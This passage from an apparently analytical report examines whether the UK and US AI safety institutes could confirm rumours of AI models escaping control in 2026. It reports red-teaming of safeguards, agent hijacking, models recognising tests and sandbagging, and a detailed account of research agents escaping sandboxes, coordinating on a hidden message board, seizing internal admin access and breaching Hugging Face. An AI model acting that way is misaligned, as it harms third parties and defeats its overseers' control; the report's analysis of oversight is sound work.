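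The Associated Press reported that by November the centre had "stopped publishing its research", in a story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Late that month, the newest item on CAISI's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still the July assessment of GLM-5.2, though the page is weak evidence on its own because it also omits the later Kimi K3 report. The evidence suggests that CAISI kept publishing about Chinese models until August and then stopped. There is no sign that it has resumed, or that it has published an assessment of any American developer's unreleased model since June.

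### CAISI's move towards the White House

According to Reuters, the three CAISI officials the administration planned to move in October would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. So one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing would also oversee its senior staff.

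A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The November report cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the administration would alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

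Both could turn out to be right. A better-funded CAISI would be more likely to know whether a rumour was true, but people would trust its statement less if they suspected the White House had edited it. CAISI also has no permanent director to defend an unwelcome finding. The head of NIST has been filling in.

The move could also affect requests under the US Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't cover the president's immediate staff or White House units that only advise him. The Act does cover some other White House offices, including the one Kratsios runs. If officials discussed an incident only with the president's closest advisers, a request might not reach the advisers' copies of any records, but it could still reach CAISI's own files.

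### Executive Order 14409

The June order created a new way for the government to test models. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks, which are standard tests, to measure how good AI models are at hacking. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
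2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their defences.

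The process is voluntary, and the order explicitly doesn't authorize compulsory licences. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also gives the commerce secretary a consulting role, through the director of NIST, but doesn't mention CAISI.

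This process, like the institutes' existing tests, measures what a model can do, so officials would hear of an internal event only if the developer mentioned it. A developer could submit a model it never meant to release, since the threshold applies to models "under development", but the 30-day window is designed for models that will be released. The order does not require anyone to report incidents. It creates a clearinghouse for security flaws, but this is meant for software bugs rather than the behaviour of AI agents.

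Conversations around the tests might reveal more. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress, observed that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming (adversarial testing) results. A company answering honestly about red-teaming could easily mention an escape. But the order makes the government's access subject to "nondisclosure requirements", so an official who learned of the escape this way might have to keep it secret.

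The administration defends the order mostly on grounds of security and speed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. The order's preamble also promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Defenders of the approach told Gold that the technology was changing too fast for fixed rules. Classifying the benchmarks also makes sense, for the same reason that AISI keeps its test methods confidential.

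But secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. That would probably improve the tests, but it wouldn't do much for a journalist trying to check a rumour, because the outside assessors would work under the same secrecy.

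The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it didn't disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date. The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026), and no public version seems to have appeared since. Gold found that even people inside the AI companies were unsure in August which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the final version has a term on incidents, or who may discuss the test results.

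If the government moves more of its testing to the NSA, public statements will probably become rarer. Some officials favoured the move over the summer, while others told Gold that the agency's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. CAISI's stated job is to lead "unclassified evaluations", which are the easiest kind to publish. Its page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks to focus on but doesn't mention loss of control. It mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in the systems of America's adversaries.

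### Ministers' control over AISI

British ministers have much the same power over AISI as the White House has over CAISI. AISI's staff are civil servants, whose code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, and no statute gives the institute a right to publish against a minister's wishes. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is also part of a government department, the Department for Transport, but unlike AISI, it has legal protection for its independence and must by law publish reports on its investigations.

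It isn't publicly known who approves AISI's publications. Routine research papers may need only a senior manager's agreement. A statement that a named American company had lost control of a model would surely go to ministers, and quite possibly to the prime minister. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser when Transformer described the institute in July 2026. Her advisory role could get her a quick decision, though he would also consider relations with Washington and the companies' investments in Britain.

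No public report describes a minister stopping an AISI publication, and the institute put its name to the Kimi K3 assessment about six weeks after CAISI was ordered to pause. This is some evidence that AISI has more freedom to publish than CAISI. But the American restrictions became public because a web page disappeared after people had seen it and because officials talked to reporters. A British minister could delay a draft by leaving it unapproved for a few weeks, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

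## What the institutes' published tests show about their view into the labs

The published agreements are vague about access, so the best evidence of what developers show the institutes comes from published tests. The table lists five from 2025 and 2026.

| What the institute tested | Institute | When | Main public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | AISI | From May 2025 until both were released that summer | OpenAI |
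| Security of ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | July 2025, with an early look before release | OpenAI |
| Hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Published April 2026 | AISI |
| Whether GPT-6 Astra attacks targets outside its task | AISI | Before release, published September 2026 | AISI |
| Hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, before release | AISI |

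### The deepest access on record

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Two months before the release, AISI started trying to break the safeguards OpenAI was building to stop ChatGPT Agent, and later GPT-5, from helping people misuse biology. The model refuses dangerous requests, separate monitor models check for anything it lets through, and OpenAI can ban accounts that are flagged too often. AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the safeguards for nearly any forbidden request.

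According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI:

- versions of its models with certain guardrails removed
- prototypes of safeguards that weren't public
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of its monitor models, which is the reasoning they write out before reaching a verdict
- tests with particular safeguards switched off, including the system that bans accounts

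No other public account of either institute's work seems to describe deeper access than this.

The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI would find a vulnerability, OpenAI would patch it, and AISI would try again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of them about configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. It found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all of them before release, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a new universal attack, and it set off so many flags that a real attacker would probably have lost the account first.

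AISI's access to the monitors' reasoning is the closest any of these cases comes to records access, because a monitor's alert could reveal a loss-of-control event. But OpenAI shared the reasoning to help AISI find weaknesses in the monitors, so AISI presumably saw how the monitors evaluated its own attacks. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that AISI saw alerts about other users or about agents run by OpenAI's own staff. The monitors were also meant to detect people misusing a model, rather than a model exceeding its limits.

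CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent for a different danger, that an outsider could take over a customer's agent. CAISI got early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The problem was serious, and finding it took skill and a good understanding of the product. OpenAI's description of the project doesn't mention internal logs or the monitors' reasoning.

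The public knows most of this because OpenAI chose to describe it in a post that also presented the company as a good partner. The next day, AISI published its own post about working with OpenAI and Anthropic, while CAISI's parent agency referred readers to the companies' accounts.

### Tests of what a model can do

In April 2026, AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could hack. AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. The model succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

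AISI then tested the model on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in its ordinary office network and never finished.

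The ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and nobody planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold for much longer.

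AISI had access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, and tested it from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. The Zero Energy test also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

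In March 2026, before these tests, a claim that a model had taken over a secure corporate network by itself would have deserved a lot of doubt, because no model had yet finished even AISI's weakly defended range. By December, the same claim about GPT-6.2 Astra was quite believable. AISI's results also support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. That judgement is about the models' abilities, which AISI could check by running them.

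### Tests of what a model is inclined to do

AISI told Mythos Preview to attack, but a model that can break into a network may never try to unless told to. In a loss-of-control event, nobody has authorised what the system does. AISI has also tested whether models are inclined to act without authorisation, and those tests are more relevant to a rumour of lost control.

The best example is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI systems had attacked real targets although their operators had asked them only to complete a cybersecurity test. AISI checked whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same before its release. The testers used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the computers and websites that the tested model interacts with, so GPT-6 Astra could attempt anything without touching a real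 system. AISI also turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the target relies on, in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations. It invented fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found that it made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

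This is strong evidence that the model will sometimes exceed its limits in that kind of situation, but weaker evidence about other situations. An agent that exceeds its limits during a hacking exercise may stay within them when an engineer asks it to clean up a database.

### Why a model test can't settle what happened

Suppose a rumour says that GPT-6 Astra attacked an outside company from OpenAI's systems on 12 August. The 29.2% result makes the rumour more believable, but it would do the same for a rumour about 11 or 13 August, when perhaps nothing happened. To find out whether an attack happened on any of those days, somebody needs evidence from the days themselves, such as network logs or the agent's transcripts.

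A reassuring test result is even less useful for denying the rumour. If an institute runs 100 simulations and sees no attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100, using the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials for 95% confidence. A developer that ran 10,000 similar tasks at that rate would have about 300 attacks. The institute could run many more simulations, but a large developer will run more tasks than any outside tester, and one attack is enough to make the rumour true.

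Even these calculations assume that the tested model and its situation match those in the rumour, and often they won't.

**Versions.** Developers save many checkpoints, or copies of a model at different stages of its training, and these can behave differently. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range that the earlier checkpoint with the same product name had not finished. Someone who cited the April report to dismiss a rumour about the newer checkpoint would have been relying on results from the earlier one.

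An event may also involve a checkpoint older than the one the institute gets. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early checkpoints since GPT-4, which helps, but a developer makes far more checkpoints than it shares.

A test can make an event look more or less likely than it was, and it is hard to say which without knowing the lab's real setup. A real company has security staff who might notice an intruder, so a model that succeeds on a test network with no security staff could fail there. But an agent working for a developer may already have valid passwords and access to the company's code, so it wouldn't need to break in. It may also be allowed to use more tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) than it could in a test. AISI stopped each Mythos Preview attempt at 100 million tokens and expected the model to do better with more.

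A model that works out it is being tested may behave better than usual. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to reveal little about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows only that an agent can discover where it is, but it could then use that knowledge to adjust its behaviour.

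Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. If GPT-6 Astra identified the websites in Petri as probably fake, it may have attacked them more readily, and the 29.2% would then overstate what it does on the real internet. The summer's incidents weaken this explanation because their targets were real. AISI's testers clearly know about these problems, since AISI has found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability and, in December 2025, published a study of ten ways to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

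### What no published test has included

The five accounts contain no mention of an institute receiving a developer's incident logs, observing a training run or testing an internal-only model. These omissions are most telling in OpenAI's list of what it gave AISI in 2025, because the company was publicizing how much it had shared and had reason to include anything more.

Mythos Preview comes closest to an internal-only model, since Anthropic considered it too powerful for general release. But Anthropic announced it publicly, so the institute didn't have to discover that it existed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, has a similar limit because it covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute chose models that were among the most capable and the most likely to end up in high-stakes uses.

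The Mythos Preview case also shows that an institute's report can leave out events that bear on loss of control. Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks, described earlier versions of Mythos acting without authorisation. One escaped a restricted environment and then advertised its success on public websites, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. AISI's April report found that the model was a capable hacker but doesn't mention the escape. AISI may well have known about it, but the report was about hacking ability.

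Developers can also be the first to report a model's abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days. AISI published its results on the model weeks later. AISI's own testing also had a gap around then. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident of its own and resumed most of its work only around the start of October.

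The records that could settle a rumour seem to exist. OpenAI says its safety measures for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring the model's chain of thought and everything it does in a task, and an alignment evaluation that must come before internal use. If an agent escaped inside the company, the monitoring records would be the obvious place to look, but there is no public sign that either institute has searched them.

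The institutes may see more than they publish. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated internally that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but it didn't publish the figure until May. Its published tests therefore don't include everything it knows, but the delay isn't evidence that developers have shown it their logs.

### How the two institutes compare

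AISI's work is much easier to see than CAISI's. In July 2026, Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. The developers wrote these cards, so the comparison doesn't depend on which institute publishes more.

Published results are still an imperfect measure of access. CAISI might have found problems that the companies or the government wanted to keep private, especially if they concerned national security. It may have tested the same models for abilities, such as help with weapons, and so had no vulnerabilities to report. It may also have found less because its staff is much smaller. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, and its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the US government's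 export controls took it offline. The results of that testing appear to have had little influence on the decision, and they haven't been made public.

The contrast between the two institutes was smaller in 2024. According to AISI, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the results were public by the end of that year. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in summer 2025 was arguably as impressive as anything AISI had done. In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports. Since then, outsiders have had little way to tell whether CAISI sees as much inside the labs as AISI does.

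CAISI's silence about a rumour is harder to interpret than AISI's. AISI regularly publishes unflattering results about American models, so its public record shows roughly what it has been examining. CAISI could have tested the model in the rumour last week or never had access to it, and its public record would look the same.

### Signs of a wider view

AISI's work has been moving closer to what happens inside developers. In spring 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself without help, and in March 2026 SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Both concern loss of control, but anyone with access to a model can run such tests without seeing a developer's systems.

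Two other projects deal more directly with developers' internal use of models. In November 2025, AISI reported on tests of several Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want. In April 2026, it described how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Developers increasingly use models for that research, so a model that sabotaged it could do damage without leaving the company. By July, AISI was also attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. These attacks can show whether a monitor would miss an incident.

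In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* went further and argued that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". It set out technical practices and controls that AISI thought developers urgently needed. An institute that helps design a company's controls will learn a lot about how the company would detect an escaped agent, and may build enough trust that the company would tell it about an escape early. But AISI said it wasn't seeking to make any of this mandatory, so how much it can see of a developer's systems will still depend on the developer.

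## Who confirmed the developers' incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that their models had hacked real-world systems, according to Gold. AISI and CAISI both had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so these incidents show what the institutes do when a developer loses control of a model. The OpenAI case is by far the best documented.

### How the OpenAI incident unfolded

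Hugging Face, the victim, hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The agents were meant to work separately and offline, but they got onto the internet by exploiting flaws in OpenAI's internal software. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke in to look for them.

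The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and its shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service. More notes follow, and the service becomes an improvised message board.
- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the internet access.
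- **26 June to 4 July:** Agents take administrator-level control of the service, and their activity eventually crashes it.
- **5 to 7 July:** Responders discover the takeover, fix the weaknesses they know about and let the tests resume.
- **8 July:** Agents get back onto the internet and rebuild the message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face, run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.
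- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

Hugging Face confirmed the attack on 16 July and said that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but that the model powering it was unknown, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

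OpenAI found the missing evidence on 20 July, when its responders discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By comparing records, the two companies established what neither had known alone. An institute would want to make this kind of check before confirming an event, but OpenAI's account of that day doesn't mention an institute.

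### The model behind it, and OpenAI's late discovery

An internal-only model did most of the hacking. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest public model at the time, and only a few OpenAI staff used it, for research.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the system as an "even more capable pre-release model", which suggests a product on its way to customers. A reader could reasonably have assumed that AISI or CAISI had tested it or soon would. A week later, OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. An institute that knew this could have corrected the impression sooner, but there is no sign that either did so in public.

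OpenAI also took about a week to find out what its agents had done. The alert came six days after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The agents were still active then, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

On 17 July, after reading about the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. If AISI had phoned OpenAI that afternoon to ask about escaped models, the company's security staff could honestly have said that they knew of no escaped model behind the attack. AISI could then have told a journalist that it wasn't aware of OpenAI's involvement, which would have been true but misleading.

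Two accounts of the discovery seem to conflict, but both can be true. OpenAI said in its July statement that its security team found the activity internally. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI didn't notice until after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, and Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement after noticing suspicious activity on its systems.

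Staff at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. The leaders who handled the takeover in early July didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

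So even with access to the records, an institute might not have spotted the danger. An AISI analyst reading the 27 June alert might have made the same judgment as OpenAI's staff, who knew the system better. But an outsider looking specifically for loss of control might have been more suspicious than the on-call staff, who were used to agents behaving oddly in hacking tests. It is hard to say which is more likely.

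### What pre-deployment testing could have revealed

The institutes' tests were more likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. AISI had evaluated it, and in its July statement OpenAI cited AISI's finding that models like it could increasingly sustain long, complex hacking operations. OpenAI added that the incident implied these "theoretical capabilities" carry over to the real world.

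Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that the outside research group Epoch AI had also expected, based on expert assessments and benchmarks, that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. A well-informed official would therefore have found the story plausible before July.

But GPT-5.6 Sol played a supporting role. Its agents reproduced an attack on a Hugging Face server and copied some private evaluation data, while the internal-only model was responsible for the main chain of break-ins. A thorough evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed little about the other model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents.

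The agents also helped each other. They shared passwords and discoveries on the message board, and some picked up work where others had stopped. OpenAI thinks this made them much more capable than any one agent working alone. Testing each agent alone would miss this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network, yet its agents ran code on a real company's servers after other agents had found a way in.

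How testers set up a test strongly affects whether it would have shown that the models were inclined to break out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some had far more room to reason than its products allow.

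After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Suppose a model compromised infrastructure in 30% of runs under research conditions and 0.3% under customer conditions. A tester who ran the customer version 100 times would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing no compromise at all. An institute would have needed to test under the research conditions, including very hard tasks, to have a good chance of seeing the problem.

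AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra did find unsanctioned attacks, but AISI ran those after the summer's incidents, when it knew what to look for.

Testing during training might have given a warning about the internal-only model. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, had risen sharply over the run. An institute that tested the model at several points in that run might have noticed the same trend, but AISI's published agreements don't provide for such testing.

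US Senator Mark Warner, who had just proposed making companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release, said the incident was "precisely why we need secure testing", according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Tests before release would have missed the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Warner also wanted agencies to have visibility "throughout the process", which could cover such a model if the process included internal research.

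Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2026) that the public needed to know more about how companies use their own AI internally, "not just testing before they release products".

### What officials said

Neither institute seems to have confirmed the OpenAI incident in a statement of its own. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, The Digital Sovereignty Brief's *The model broke out and then broke in* (2026) reported that neither AISI nor Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published anything about it. AISI doesn't appear to have published a statement devoted to the incident since then, and neither does CAISI.

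AISI said that week that a model it was testing had tried to hack its own test systems, but it didn't name the developer. This was a different event from the OpenAI hack, but Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reported it as part of the British government's reaction to that hack, so it is easy to mistake for a confirmation.

By September, AISI was treating the summer's incidents as established facts in its report on GPT-6 Astra. That is some endorsement of the developers' accounts, but it came weeks after them, and AISI mentioned the incidents to explain why it had run a test, not to present evidence that they had happened.

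Both institutes were in some disarray when OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. The British government abolished AISI's parent department that same day. A day earlier, Mitchell (2026) had reported in *SCOOP* that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months. The White House was also restricting CAISI's public communications. But the institutes still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, so they could evidently publish findings, at least about a Chinese model's abilities.

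The FBI probably knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face said publicly that it had reported the incident to law enforcement, but did not name the agencies. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had replied by the time *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) was published. The FBI can obtain a company's records through the courts, so it was better placed than CAISI to establish what happened. It also had less reason to discuss the incident, since police forces rarely comment on possible investigations.

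The White House acknowledged the incident but didn't confirm OpenAI's account of it. An official told Reuters on 23 July that Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation. The official was responding to OpenAI's announcement, and Reuters didn't report who briefed Kratsios or when. In August, five Democratic senators cited the incident as an example of the administration being too passive, according to CyberScoop.

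Narayan, the AI minister, made the first official comment in Britain when he told the Financial Times that the breach carried "material national security risks", as The Digital Sovereignty Brief noted. He clearly believed the breach had happened, but he may have been relying on the two companies' public statements like everybody else. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said it was aware of the recent hacking incidents and was monitoring developments, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Unlike AISI, the regulator can legally require a company to provide information, although its remit is personal data.

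Chi Onwurah's letter from the House of Commons science committee was the best chance to get more information from the government. She asked Narayan on 4 September what the government made of the incident, how confident it was in the developers' own testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She requested an answer by 18 September and said she intended to publish it, but no published reply has been found. Even a full reply might not have shown whether AISI knew about the incident before the public did, because she didn't ask.

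It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI told AISI or CAISI before its July statement. The statement doesn't name any government body that OpenAI had informed, and it mentions AISI only as the source of test results. Companies don't always disclose private contacts in a blog post, so OpenAI may have told one or both institutes. But it announced its role in the attack only about a day after making the connection, so any advance notice of that role would have been short. It could have told them about the takeover of its internal service two weeks earlier, if it had seen the significance.

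Without an independent official account, people argued over the company's version. In the headline of its statement, OpenAI said that it and Hugging Face would "partner" to address the incident. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called this "a masterclass in branding and marketing" on LinkedIn and said it played down what OpenAI had done, Combs reported. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, from September, says the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later came to see misaligned models as the cause. AISI has staff who work on both security and misalignment, and could have helped the public understand the incident in July.

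### Anthropic and Meta

Less is public about the other two incidents. By 4 August, Anthropic had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and reached other organisations' systems, according to ITPro. A briefing from the same day by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) described what Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed as hacking incidents during security evaluations. Gold's report later in August also included Meta. Neither ITPro nor Gold says who first noticed these incidents or how long that took.

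| Developer | Who noticed first | Who told the public | Time to disclosure | Statement by AISI or CAISI confirming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its models | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 3 days after the intrusion ended for the attack, 8 days for the models behind it | None known |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic, by 4 August | Unclear | None known |
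| Meta | Unclear | Meta, by late August | Unclear | None known |

The last column's entries for Anthropic and Meta are weak evidence because so little detail is available about either incident. An institute quite possibly helped in private or made a brief comment that drew no attention.

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including OpenAI's logs, and he found both companies' replies inadequate (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Two research organisations outside government, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the main independent inquiry into how OpenAI's models had behaved, at the company's invitation.

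*UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reports that by October Narayan was saying more needed to be done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. In August he had told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if necessary. Such a rule would have the same weakness as Warner's proposal for an incident like OpenAI's.

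### Events that never reach an outsider

All three incidents involved other organisations' systems, and the public knows about them because someone chose to disclose them. Toner pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI case came to light only because the two companies voluntarily disclosed it. She argued that no existing policy on the risks of frontier models would have required anyone to alert the public or even a government body.

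Hugging Face had its own evidence and good reason to tell its customers about a break-in. After that, OpenAI couldn't have kept the whole event secret, and Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name in its records. An event confined to a developer's own machines has no outside victim to report it, so we can't infer from the three known incidents how many others there were. There may have been only three or four in total if nearly every escape reaches an outsider who then speaks up, but there could have been about thirty if only one in ten does.

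Developers sometimes disclose more than they have to. Anthropic had described an escape by an early version of Mythos in the model's system card. OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that its models had used publicly exposed passwords or keys to get into a few accounts on other services, some of them during other tests. The owners might never have noticed. OpenAI's disclosure is evidence of openness, but the company found these cases while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, and it was going to contact the owners anyway. The disclosure doesn't show what OpenAI would do about an escape that affected nobody else and happened when nobody was asking questions.

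The takeover of OpenAI's internal service between 26 June and 5 July is a better guide. Agents had unauthorized administrator-level control of the service, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover this and shut them out. That fits the definition of a loss-of-control event, though it was still internal at that stage. OpenAI repaired the service, reported a security flaw to the software's maker and restarted its tests. Its July statement on the Hugging Face attack didn't mention the takeover. The August technical report mentioned it as background to the later break-in. If the agents had gone no further, the only outsiders to hear about it might have been the software company's engineers, who needed to fix the bug.

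## The incident AISI witnessed in its own tests

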